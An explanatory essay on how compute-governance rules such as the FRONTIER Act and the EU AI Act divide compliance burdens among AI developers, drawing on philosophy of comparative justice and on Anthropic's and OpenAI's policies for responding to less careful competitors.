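# Sharing compliance burdens fairly among AI developers under compute governance

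## What does a compute-governance regime ask of AI developers?

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power that developers use to build and run it. A government may require a company to report its largest training runs, seek permission before starting them, test and secure the resulting models, or stay under a limit on computing power. Each requirement burdens developers, but rarely equally. The burden also depends partly on competitors, because a laboratory that holds a model back for safety testing loses more if its rivals release theirs on schedule. Designers of such a regime therefore have to decide how to divide the burden among developers, and whether one developer's share should change when the others do less than theirs.

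### Compute, and why regulators use it

"Compute" can mean the hardware itself or the amount of calculation a task takes. Legal rules mostly concern the amount, which is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total number of FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, a chip's rating in FLOP per second is the car's speed. As an invented example, if 10,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations per second for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) without a pause, the run takes 10^4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 = 8.64 × 10^25 FLOP. The same run takes 24 million chip-hours (10,000 chips for 2,400 hours), a more convenient unit for anyone renting the chips.

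Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the total before training begins, so regulators can use it as a rough early indicator of a model's capabilities. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) identifies four other properties that make compute useful for governance. It is detectable, because a large training run often takes thousands of specialised chips in one data centre that draws a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that a seller or a state can withhold. It is quantifiable, so officials can measure and check it. Its supply chain is also concentrated, with a small number of firms dominating several key steps, including chip design and fabrication, so a government has few firms to monitor. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to control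 because people can easily copy and share them.

Compute is only a proxy for danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months, so after a year or two, a model of the same ability can be trained with too little compute to reach a fixed threshold. Regulators and researchers also disagree on what to count. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long phase in which a model learns from a broad range of data. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Two companies with equally capable models can fall on different sides of a threshold because their compute was counted differently.

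For these reasons, the same article recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and cites the exemption of small companies, universities and individual researchers as an advantage. Choosing such a filter is already a decision about how to share the compliance burden, and a blunt one, because developers below the threshold bear none of it.

### Four kinds of duty, in force and proposed

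Reporting and audit are the requirements best established in law. The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, requires developers of models above a compute threshold to evaluate them and report serious incidents. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have frontier-safety statutes, though New York's does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names these statutes as the closest counterparts to a pending federal bill on transparency, outside verification and incident reporting. Existing federal requirements, however, have loosened. President Biden's 2023 executive order contained the first compute threshold in force anywhere, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Trump's own order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary review of advanced models before release, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order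 reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) explains.

A second kind of duty goes beyond disclosure and requires developers to reduce risk, for instance by securing a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) against theft or by withholding a capability that testers found dangerous. The EU's Act requires developers above its threshold to mitigate systemic risks and protect their models against intrusion. In Washington, such duties are still proposals. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, and other lawmakers want developers to keep a working "kill switch".

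Neither the EU nor any US state requires developers to get permission before training. Sastry and colleagues discuss one way to require it, multiparty control, in which no single party could decide alone to go ahead with a risky training run. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

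The main bipartisan bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), comes close to requiring permission. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. But the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, and no official decides whether the planned run may go ahead. The bill does let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 90 days at a time under a final order, which the Secretary must justify if the developer contests it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated a draft with a narrower power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. Under both texts, a developer may proceed until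 the government makes a case against it, whereas a permission rule would put the burden of making the case on the developer.

The most intrusive duty is a limit on compute itself. Sastry and colleagues list "compute caps" among possible enforcement tools, with physical restrictions on how many chips can be networked together. No EU or US law caps the compute that a domestic developer may use for training, but American export controls restrict what Chinese developers can get. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but that none had shipped by then. They also report that in November the department moved against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Because these controls depend first on the buyer's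 country, they are a poor model for a cap meant to be fair among developers, though they show that a government can ration access to chips.

It is unclear what Congress will add. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in early December on which ideas could reach a final law. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the two lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, is reworking it so that stricter state laws would survive, but her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. The states' record suggests some caution about expecting the more demanding proposals to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign and voluntary rules up to June 2026, concludes that the most pro-regulatory bills failed while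 modest ones that mirror industry practice passed. If so, existing state laws require little of the leading companies that they were not already doing.

### The White House accord

Alongside the statutes and bills stands a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on what it calls "super intelligence". Its text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

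- internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they turn up.

The signatories committed to these steps "regardless of whether this is required of companies". Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text allows for later legislation. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had previously promised them. It also quotes Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, who instead wanted legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" among developers.

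Officials later set milestones at a meeting with the companies on 3 December 2026, CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement. SpaceX attended for xAI, which it now owns. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" convene the board committee by that date to review compliance, which is a softer commitment. The four layers include no compute threshold and do not limit training. In the terms used above, the companies have mostly promised monitoring and audit, and they have also promised to fix any problems found.

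### What compliance costs

Three imaginary developers make the costs easier to compare. All the figures for them are invented.

| Developer | Compute per year | Revenue per year | Spending on AI development per year | Tier under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 million chip-hours | $6 billion | $6 billion | very large |
| B | 300 million chip-hours | $1 billion | $2 billion | large |
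| C | 100 million chip-hours | $100 million | $250 million | frontier developer only |

Each developer has trained at least one model above the bill's compute threshold. The tiers are based on the assumption that yearly revenue and spending hold for three years, the period over which the bill measures them.

The most visible cost is paperwork, which includes paying staff to write safety plans and file reports, as well as lawyers' and auditors' fees. Much of this cost is fixed. If a set of reports costs $5 million a year to prepare, A spends less than 0.1% of its revenue on them and C spends 5%. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, makes a similar point about state rules, arguing that inconsistent requirements weigh most heavily on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He has an interest in a single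 national standard, but fixed costs do take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. This is also a reason to give C fewer reports to write, as the FRONTIER Act does.

Safeguards such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities, securing its weights and monitoring its use require engineers and chips, and their cost grows with the number of models and how dangerous they are. Only spending that a developer wouldn't have made anyway counts as a burden of the regime. If developer A would have secured its weights without a rule, requiring it to do so adds little to its burden, while developer C may have to build the same protection from scratch.

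A developer's costs for paperwork and safeguards depend little on what its rivals do. An auditor charges it roughly the same whether or not a rival has hired one. Auditors may raise their prices when every developer needs one, and published safety research makes the next company's testing cheaper, but these effects are small. A developer could budget reasonably well for both paperwork and safeguards without knowing anything about its rivals.

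When a rule delays releases, a developer's place in the market depends on whether its competitors also comply. Suppose developer B plans to release a model in March and developer A plans to release a comparable one in May, and a new rule requires three months of testing first. If both comply, B releases in June and A in August, so B keeps its two-month lead. If only B complies, B releases in June and A in May, so B falls a month behind, even though it acts the same way and spends the same amount on testers in both cases. In general, if B waits d_B months and A waits d_A months, B's lead changes by d_A − d_B, which is zero in the first case and minus three in the second.

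Even when every developer waits, each still loses three months of sales from its new model, and users wait longer for any benefits. Losing a lead could matter a great deal to B if large customers sign long contracts with whichever developer releases first, but very little to C if C serves hospitals in one country with a product that A does not sell.

Different duties impose different burdens. A reporting rule mostly creates paperwork, while a permission requirement or a cap on compute mostly delays training or prevents some models from being trained at all. Required safeguards fall in between, because a test required before release also delays the release. Most of the relevant law now in force in the United States concerns reporting, so it is so far only a modest problem there that one developer's burden can depend on another's conduct. It would become a large problem under a pause, a permit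 system or a cap.

### The duty, the test and the payer

Arguments about whether a rule is fair often fail to separate what the duty is, how to judge whether a developer has met it, and who pays. The audit provisions of the FRONTIER Act show how distinct these questions can be.

Both A and B would have to retain an independent auditor every year. The auditor would check whether the developer has substantially complied with its own published safety framework. Federal regulations would set minimum contents for these frameworks, but a company that promised little beyond the minimum would find the audit easier to pass than one that promised a lot. Because A is in the top tier, a licensed verification organisation would also assess whether A achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its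 catastrophic risk. Neither test compares A with B, but a framework must also explain how the developer incorporates "widely-accepted" industry practices, and what is widely accepted changes with what other companies do.

The developer hires the auditor and may pay for the work, provided that the fee does not depend on the result. Large developers would also pay fees to cover the cost of the federal register. An earlier draft from the same two sponsors funded oversight with public money, giving the Commerce Department office in charge $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Someone who thinks it unfair to make a small company pay for audits may not object if the public or A pays for them.

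The fee clause contains no formula for dividing the cost. If the register costs $3 million a year, A and B could pay $1.5 million each, or they could pay in proportion to compute, with A paying $2 million and B paying $1 million. C is below the tier and owes nothing. If B never registers, the Under Secretary of Commerce, who sets the fees, may have to collect the whole $3 million from A, so even a paperwork cost would depend on whether a rival complies.

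## Should a developer be judged on its own conduct or by comparison with others?

If developer B never registers under the FRONTIER Act and the government collects B's fee from developer A, A can object that it is paying more than its share. Philosophers call this objection comparative because A has to mention B to make it. If an auditor wrongly reports that A skipped a safety test, A can object without mentioning any other company, so they call that objection noncomparative.

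A regulator can and should decide whether a developer's model is safe enough to release without looking at other developers. Deciding how much a developer should pay towards the regulator's work does require comparison, because whether its payment is fair depends on what the others pay. Setting penalties requires both judging the developer's own conduct and comparing it with other developers.

### Feinberg's distinction

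Joel Feinberg distinguished comparative from noncomparative justice in "Noncomparative Justice" (*Philosophical Review*, 1974). Both mean giving people what they are due, but they require different information to determine what that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry "Justice" illustrates this with a pie. To know how large a slice John should get, one has to know how many other people have a claim to the pie and on what principle to divide it. But if someone has already promised John the whole pie, that promise is enough to determine his share.

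Wang and Liu (2019) explain in *Comparativity or Immanence* that Feinberg's principle for comparative justice is equal treatment, which arbitrary discrimination violates. The equality may be absolute or proportional, and may concern shares, opportunities or the attention people receive, depending on what is being distributed. Comparative justice applies when someone divides limited goods or tasks among a group, and when a judge or official administers a general rule and has to treat everyone under it alike.

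Noncomparative justice instead requires the judge to measure each person against an objective standard. Once the judge knows what a person is due based on their own rights or merits, information about other people cannot logically change the answer. Feinberg lists three areas where this kind of justice can fail: punishments and rewards, the grading of merit, and derogatory judgments. The auditor's false report about A is a derogatory judgment, and it would wrong A just as much if the auditor had also lied about every other developer.

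According to Hurka in *Desert*, Feinberg also contrasted wages with punishments. A worker who complains of an unfair wage is always comparing her income with that of other workers or her employer. But a penal system can be unjust even if it ranks every crime correctly, because all its punishments may be too severe, as they would be if it executed car thieves.

Giving developers what their own conduct deserves sometimes conflicts with treating them fairly in comparison with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which cites Feinberg on such conflicts, imagines several candidates who equally deserve an academic honour when there are too few honours to go round. Honouring only some of them is unfair to the rest by comparison, while honouring nobody treats them all alike but gives each less than their own work deserves. A regulator could face the same choice if it may license only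 two very large training runs a year and three developers have met every safety condition. If it licenses two, the third has a comparative complaint. If it licenses none, all three go without something they have earned. Drawing lots would at least give them equal chances without wasting the permits.

A rule can also use comparison in two separate places, the basis for treating a developer a certain way and the treatment itself. The FRONTIER Act's test of whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk concerns only the developer being judged, whereas a requirement to be as careful as the most careful competitor has a comparative basis. A fine of twice whatever another developer pays is a comparative treatment, unlike a fixed fine of $10 million.

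Wang and Liu doubt that any standard is wholly independent of other people, since a rule presupposes a community that has to agree on what counts as merit. They are right about where standards come from, as officials would probably look at what several laboratories can already do before writing a testing standard. Once they have written it, though, A passes or fails on its own tests, whatever B's results are. The exception is a standard that changes with industry practice, such as the bill's reference to "widely-accepted" practices. If most developers dropped a safeguard, A could arguably drop it too.

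### Hurka on punishment and pay

Samuel Scheffler defended John Rawls's view that desert can be a foundation of criminal justice but not of economic justice. He argued that what a person deserves depends only on facts about that person, whereas a just share of wealth depends on what everybody else gets. Hurka replied that desert has both a noncomparative and a comparative side, which he calls individualistic and holistic, and that the mix of the two differs between punishment and pay.

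On the individualistic side, each criminal offence has an ideally deserved punishment. A sentence is worse the further it departs from that ideal, and it worsens faster when too harsh than when too lenient. The holistic side concerns only the pattern of punishments across offenders. For two offences with seriousness s_A and s_B and punishments of severity p_A and p_B, the pattern is best when p_A / p_B = s_A / s_B.

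Hurka thinks a theory of punishment needs both principles. The ratio between two equally guilty people's punishments is the same whether each spends a week in prison or fifty years, so the holistic principle cannot distinguish a lenient system from a brutal one. It also does not apply when there is only one offender. The individualistic principle is incomplete too, because the ideal punishment is never exact. For some crimes, any sentence between one and two years may be equally fitting. If a judge gives one offender a year and another two years for the same crime, neither gets more than he deserves, but the second can still complain that he was treated more harshly than the first.

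*More on the Comparative Nature of Desert* (2013) offers a starker case, in which God sends Adam to burn in hell and largely spares Eve, although the two are equally guilty. God tells Adam that he got what he deserved and has no reason to complain. Adam's treatment still seems unfair, even though God's argument sounds hard to answer. Ernest van den Haag, whom Hurka quotes, would have sided with God, since he held that a guilty person is no less guilty when others escape punishment.

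Hurka thinks pay works differently. He measures what workers deserve by multiplying their contribution to others by their effort, so someone who works hard at counting blades of grass deserves nothing, because it contributes nothing to others. But contribution and effort determine only the ratios between incomes, not the amounts. The same work earns much more in a rich economy than in a poor one, and Hurka sees no difference in desert between the two if each divides its income proportionally. He points to professional sport, where players who had accepted their salaries demand more once a player of similar ability gets a rise.

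His main support for this is intuition, and others disagree. David Miller holds that workers deserve an income equal to what they add to production, which one can state without comparing their pay with anyone else's. Hurka replies that for a musician or a masseur, the only measure of that contribution is what customers pay, so Miller's view would be a tautology about market pay.

These examples concern people, so applying them to companies takes some care. A company does not suffer as a prisoner does, so its complaints matter mainly because of its employees, investors and customers. A compliance burden is also not a wage and usually not a punishment, but part of the contrast between the two still applies. A fine for breaking a safety rule can be too high for what the developer did, even if every developer pays the same fine. An audit bill is more like a wage, because there is no particular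 sum that a developer deserves to be charged.

### Four cases

Suppose A and B must both do three months of safety testing before releasing a model. Each can comply or not, so there are four possible outcomes. Under Feinberg's distinction, A has the following complaints across them.

| Outcome | To the regulator | To B | To the public at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | Noncomparative, if the test does nothing for safety. Comparative, if it costs A far more than B for no good reason | None | At most, that the public should help pay for its own protection |
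| A complies, B does not | Comparative, if the regulator knows about B and does nothing | Comparative: B gained three months on A by breaking a rule that A kept | At most, that the public should pay for better enforcement |
| A does not comply, B does | Noncomparative, if the penalty is too high for the violation | None; B has a complaint against A | None |
| Neither complies | Comparative, if the regulator penalises A and spares B. Noncomparative, if A's penalty is too high | None that B could not also make against A | None |

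In every row, A can raise its noncomparative complaint about a useless test, because that complaint doesn't depend on who complies. The public has a complaint against any developer that breaks a justified rule, whatever the other developer does.

A has the strongest complaint when it complies and B does not, because B then gets ahead by breaking a rule that bound them both. Losing a three-month lead is not in itself unjust, since A would have no complaint if B had overtaken it through better engineering. A's complaint fits the old principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions in connection with compensation. The complaint gives A a reason to demand that B lose the advantage, but it does little to justify exposing people to an untested model from A, since those people did not break the rule. Whether B's violation nevertheless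 changes how much A has to do is a question about duties under partial compliance.

The strength of A's complaint to the regulator depends on what the regulator did. Hurka draws a parallel with unsolved murders, which let some murderers escape punishment, yet nobody takes this as a reason to abolish severe punishments. He suggests several explanations: catching every murderer would use up money that could do good elsewhere; the state merely allows this disparity, whereas it causes the disparity that comes from discriminatory sentencing; and if unsolved cases are spread evenly across society, everyone who commits murder runs the same risk of punishment. By the same reasoning, A has a weak complaint if inspectors check both companies equally often and happen to miss B's violation. It has a much stronger one if they inspect A every month and B once a year for no good reason, or if they find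 B's violation and ignore it.

A's complaint is less clear when B operates in a country beyond the regulator's reach. The regulator has no power over B, so it has not treated the two companies differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think comparative principles apply only among people who stand in a certain relationship, such as living under the same coercive laws. On that view, A cannot make a comparative complaint to its regulator about a foreign rival. A could still complain that governments failed to agree on common rules when they were able to, but that complaint is against several states together and is harder to remedy.

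### Duties, verdicts and costs

A comparative complaint is weakest when it concerns a duty to prevent harm. Developer C, the smallest of the three, would be exempt from the FRONTIER Act's annual audit. If C's models turned out to be as dangerous as A's, A could fairly call the exemption arbitrary. But the sensible response would be to audit C, because excusing A as well would leave two developers of dangerous models unaudited.

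The complaint carries more weight when the duty is a share of a limited total. Suppose that A and B want to use a combined 900 million chip-hours next year, but a cap allows only 600 million. We can't work out how many of those hours A should have by inspecting its safety record alone, because A's share also depends on B's claim. John Broome's theory of fairness is one proposal for dividing a limited total like this.

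A finding that a developer broke a rule, and the penalty attached to it, must first be accurate about that developer. Telech and Tierney (2019), in *The Comparative Nonarbitrariness Norm of Blame*, treat this as the most central condition on blame, which is appropriate only if the person is blameworthy and only in proportion. They think blame is also subject to a comparative norm. If developer A skipped a required test, the finding against it is still true even if the regulator mistakenly finds that developer B carried out the test. Comparison matters more for the size of the penalty. If any fine from $8 million to $12 million would suit the violation, a regulator that fines A $12 million and B $8 million for the same conduct has fined neither excessively, but A is entitled to ask why it is paying 50% more. Lawyers discuss whether A can escape a penalty altogether because B did under the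 heading of selective enforcement.

Comparative complaints are strongest when they concern costs, because nothing about A alone shows whether it should pay half the cost of the federal register or two-thirds. But if the fees raised ten times what the register costs to run and the surplus paid for nothing useful, A and B would both be overpaying, however fairly the regulator had divided the bill. Compliance costs therefore differ from pay as Hurka understands it, because there is a right total as well as a right way to divide it.

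### When every developer breaks the rule

A purely comparative standard is open to a levelling-down objection, because it counts it as an improvement when a developer doing well drops to the level of one doing badly. Suppose a safety rule requires 100 tests of a dangerous capability. Developer A runs all 100, while developer B runs only ten and is not penalised. A notices this and cuts its own tests to ten. The regulator now treats neither developer worse than the other, but the people the tests were meant to protect are worse off than before.

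*Distributive Justice*, an overview of theories of justice, illustrates the same weakness. It describes comparative fairness as everyone getting the same proportion of what they are due, even if that is only 10%. Fairness in the full sense requires that everyone get all of it.

Comparing developers with the public explains only part of what is wrong with skipping tests. A comparativist might reply that developers save money while the public bears the risk, and that is unfair. But suppose the developers' staff and investors faced the same danger as everybody else, and the savings went to the public as lower prices. It would still be wrong to expose people to a dangerous model after a tenth of the required testing, even though the imbalance would be gone.

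Hurka's answer is better. He claims only that levelling down improves things in one respect, and he accepts that noncomparative considerations can outweigh this gain. His main example is the argument that American states should abolish the death penalty because courts apply it more readily to black murderers than to white ones. Some versions assume that the people on death row deserve to be there and that others who deserve the same have escaped, so abolition would be levelling down. Hurka thinks such considerations can have force.

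David Dolinko objects that this gives comparisons between offenders too much weight. If unequal treatment is a reason to replace execution with a 25-year sentence, and courts then give white offenders only 20 years, it is also a reason to replace 25 years with 20. If the discrimination continues, the argument eventually leads to no punishment at all. Hurka replies that the first small reduction below the ideal punishment does little harm, but each further reduction does more, so at some point the harm outweighs the gain in equality.

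Suppose the ideal fine for a violation is $10 million, the harm of an inadequate fine is the square of the shortfall in millions, and closing a $2 million gap between two developers' fines is worth 6 units. The regulator fines A $10 million and B $8 million for the same violation. Reducing A's fine to $8 million does 2² = 4 units of harm and brings a gain of 6, so it is an improvement overall. If the regulator goes on favouring B and reduces its fine to $6 million, matching that for A would do a further 4² − 2² = 12 units of harm for the same gain of 6, so the levelling down should stop. Hurka's actual calculation is more complicated because he measures inequality by ratios, but his argument has the same structure.

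Cutting A's safety tests from 100 to ten would clearly do more harm than good. It would remove most of the public's protection, and its only benefit would be that A no longer does more than B. It would be better to make them equal by requiring B to run the other 90 tests. Hurka thinks it is always wrong on balance to level up punishments, since that means punishing someone more than they deserve. This objection does not apply to a justified safety duty, because B owed the other 90 tests all along.

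Some philosophers reject even Hurka's modest claim. Phillip Montague finds it "plainly unacceptable" to deny some people what they deserve because others are not getting it. This disagreement matters little for safety rules, because a comparativist who accepts Hurka's answer already agrees that the public's claim to protection does not come from comparing developers.

### When the same rule costs one developer more

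Noncomparative justice has trouble explaining why a rule might be unfair if every developer can meet it but one must pay far more to do so. Suppose a regulator requires developers to run their safety tests on one manufacturer's chips. Developer A already uses those chips, and its tests cost $2 million. Developer B uses equally suitable chips from another manufacturer and has to rewrite its software, so its tests cost $40 million. Both can afford to comply, both pass, and the regulator judges each accurately. Neither seems to have been wronged when each is considered separately against the standard.

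B's complaint is still reasonable. Its models are no more dangerous than A's and its record is no worse, so no relevant difference explains why B pays twenty times as much. If the approved chips were the only ones that kept a reliable record of the tests, the regulator would have a reason for the rule and B's complaint would be weaker.

A defender of noncomparative justice can reply that B's complaint is really about waste. B could have achieved the same safety for much less on its own chips, and a regulator should not impose needless costs on anyone. If A had to pay $40 million too, B would still be wasting money, so at least part of its complaint has nothing to do with A. The reply works fairly well in this example.

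A principle against needless costs works less well when nobody is wasting money. Suppose the regulator can choose between two rules that protect the public equally and each cost $42 million in total. Under Rule 1, developer A pays $2 million and developer B pays $40 million. Under Rule 2, each pays $21 million. Each developer can object to one rule because the other would save it $19 million, so the principle gives the regulator no way to choose. A comparative principle favours Rule 2, provided that A and B are alike in every relevant respect.

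Another noncomparative reply draws on Derek Parfit's distinction, discussed by Hurka, between believing that equality is good and believing that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Someone who holds only the second belief can say that an extra million in costs matters more when a developer is already paying more. If the weight of a burden is, say, the square of its cost in millions, the total is 2² + 40² = 1,604 under Rule 1 and 21² + 21² = 882 under Rule 2. The lower total makes Rule 2 better, even though the calculation weighs each developer's burden separately and doesn't use the gap between them.

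The two approaches differ only if there is a Rule 3 that costs both developers $40 million and protects nobody any better. Someone who values equality must consider Rule 3 better than Rule 1 in one respect, while someone who goes by the squared costs sees only another $38 million of expense for A. But few people would want a regulator to choose Rule 3. For a regulator dividing a fixed cost, the harder problem is deciding what counts as an equal burden when the developers differ in size. With the revenues assumed earlier, Rule 2 would take 0.35% of A's revenue for the year and 2.1% of B's.

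## What have AI developers said they will do if competitors are less careful?

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It then limited its strictest promises to cases where it is well ahead of its competitors or they are careful too. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system with weaker protections. Both policies are voluntary, and each company can change its own.

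### Anthropic's move away from an absolute standard

Anthropic published the first version of its framework for catastrophic risk, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". This standard was absolute, in that whether Anthropic met it depended only on Anthropic's own models and safeguards.

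Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, split the old promise into plans that Anthropic expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations describe what it would take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, and Anthropic does not commit to following them alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explains that the total risk depends on several developers, so if one of them paused to add protections while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

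The gap between what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry widens as the danger grows. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for the industry. For models that could help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on early detection. Its recommendation for the industry is much stricter. Under it, developers should make a strong argument that even well-funded groups could not reliably get round the safeguards or steal the model. That would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation.

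For the most advanced models, Anthropic recommends that developers defend against the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime, and says that developers inside the regime need not treat one another as threats. A developer in the regime could therefore spend less on guarding its models if its rivals joined too.

Even the plans that do not depend on what competitors do are only loosely binding. Anthropic says that the goals in its safety roadmap are public and that it will grade itself on them, but that they are "not hard commitments". It does commit to publishing a risk report every three to six months.

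Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. According to Anthropic's page of updates (2026), version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

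### Three scenarios

In version 3.1, the appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations.

| Scenario | Trigger | Evidence needed | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will have one soon | Clear evidence about competitors | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
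| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Strong evidence about all of them | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence about that protection | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, without necessarily delaying |

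Anthropic sets a high bar for "highly capable". Either its models must be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress must have doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if better algorithms and more compute normally give a ninefold improvement in a year, they would have to give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

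Anthropic may be close to that bar. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But METR's estimate compares the current pace with last year's, while Anthropic's test compares it with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, which may be different.

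Anthropic holds itself to something close to its old absolute standard, but only while it has a significant lead. Suppose it is eight months ahead, needs ten months of safety work, and considers a lead of less than two months insignificant. If its rivals progress at the expected speed, its promise stops applying after six months, with four months of safety work left to do.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is also fragile, because it applies only if *all* the relevant competitors are careful. If four rivals have excellent safeguards and a fifth has poor ones, Anthropic has not promised to delay until it matches the four.

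General upleveling also applies to less advanced models, but it requires less. It doesn't cover protections that would cost Anthropic far more than they cost the competitor. The aim is for developers to copy one another's best practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls this a "Race to the Top". He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so.

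### When a capable competitor is careless

The appendix contains no promise to delay if Anthropic and a competitor both have highly capable models and the competitor's safeguards are weak. In that situation, Anthropic is not clearly in the lead, and its competitors are not all careful. General upleveling might still apply if the careless competitor had one good protection, but it would not require a delay. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for changing the policy, so the omission is unlikely to be an oversight.

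Anthropic also makes no firm promise for cases where it cannot tell which situation it is in. It expects such cases to be common and says it will use its best judgment. It is also hard to decide how much evidence about rivals a developer should need.

Even in these cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing, and it has to explain itself if it goes ahead partly because other developers' systems are dangerous too. It calls this reasoning marginal risk analysis, which means arguing that its own systems add relatively little to the danger that other systems unavoidably pose. For instance, if terrorists could already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, a second such model might make little difference.

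A company can make this argument honestly and still share responsibility for the danger. If developers A and B both release equally dangerous models, withdrawing either one would barely reduce the danger. Each can therefore truthfully say that its own model adds almost no risk, even though the two developers are together responsible for all of it.

Anthropic's procedure partly guards against misuse of the marginal argument, which holds that a developer's models add little to the risk competitors already create. If Anthropic relies on this argument while the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and protections, how that affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must also acknowledge when its own models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible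 for the policy decide whether to go ahead. When the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the risk report. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to go ahead quietly, but they don't prevent it from going ahead.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a "Critical" one could introduce new ways. OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it deploys a system at the High level, and for Critical systems it requires them during development too. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company announced an exception. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards,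 OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements, provided that it first does the following:

- rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has actually changed;
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keeps its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably than the other developer's.

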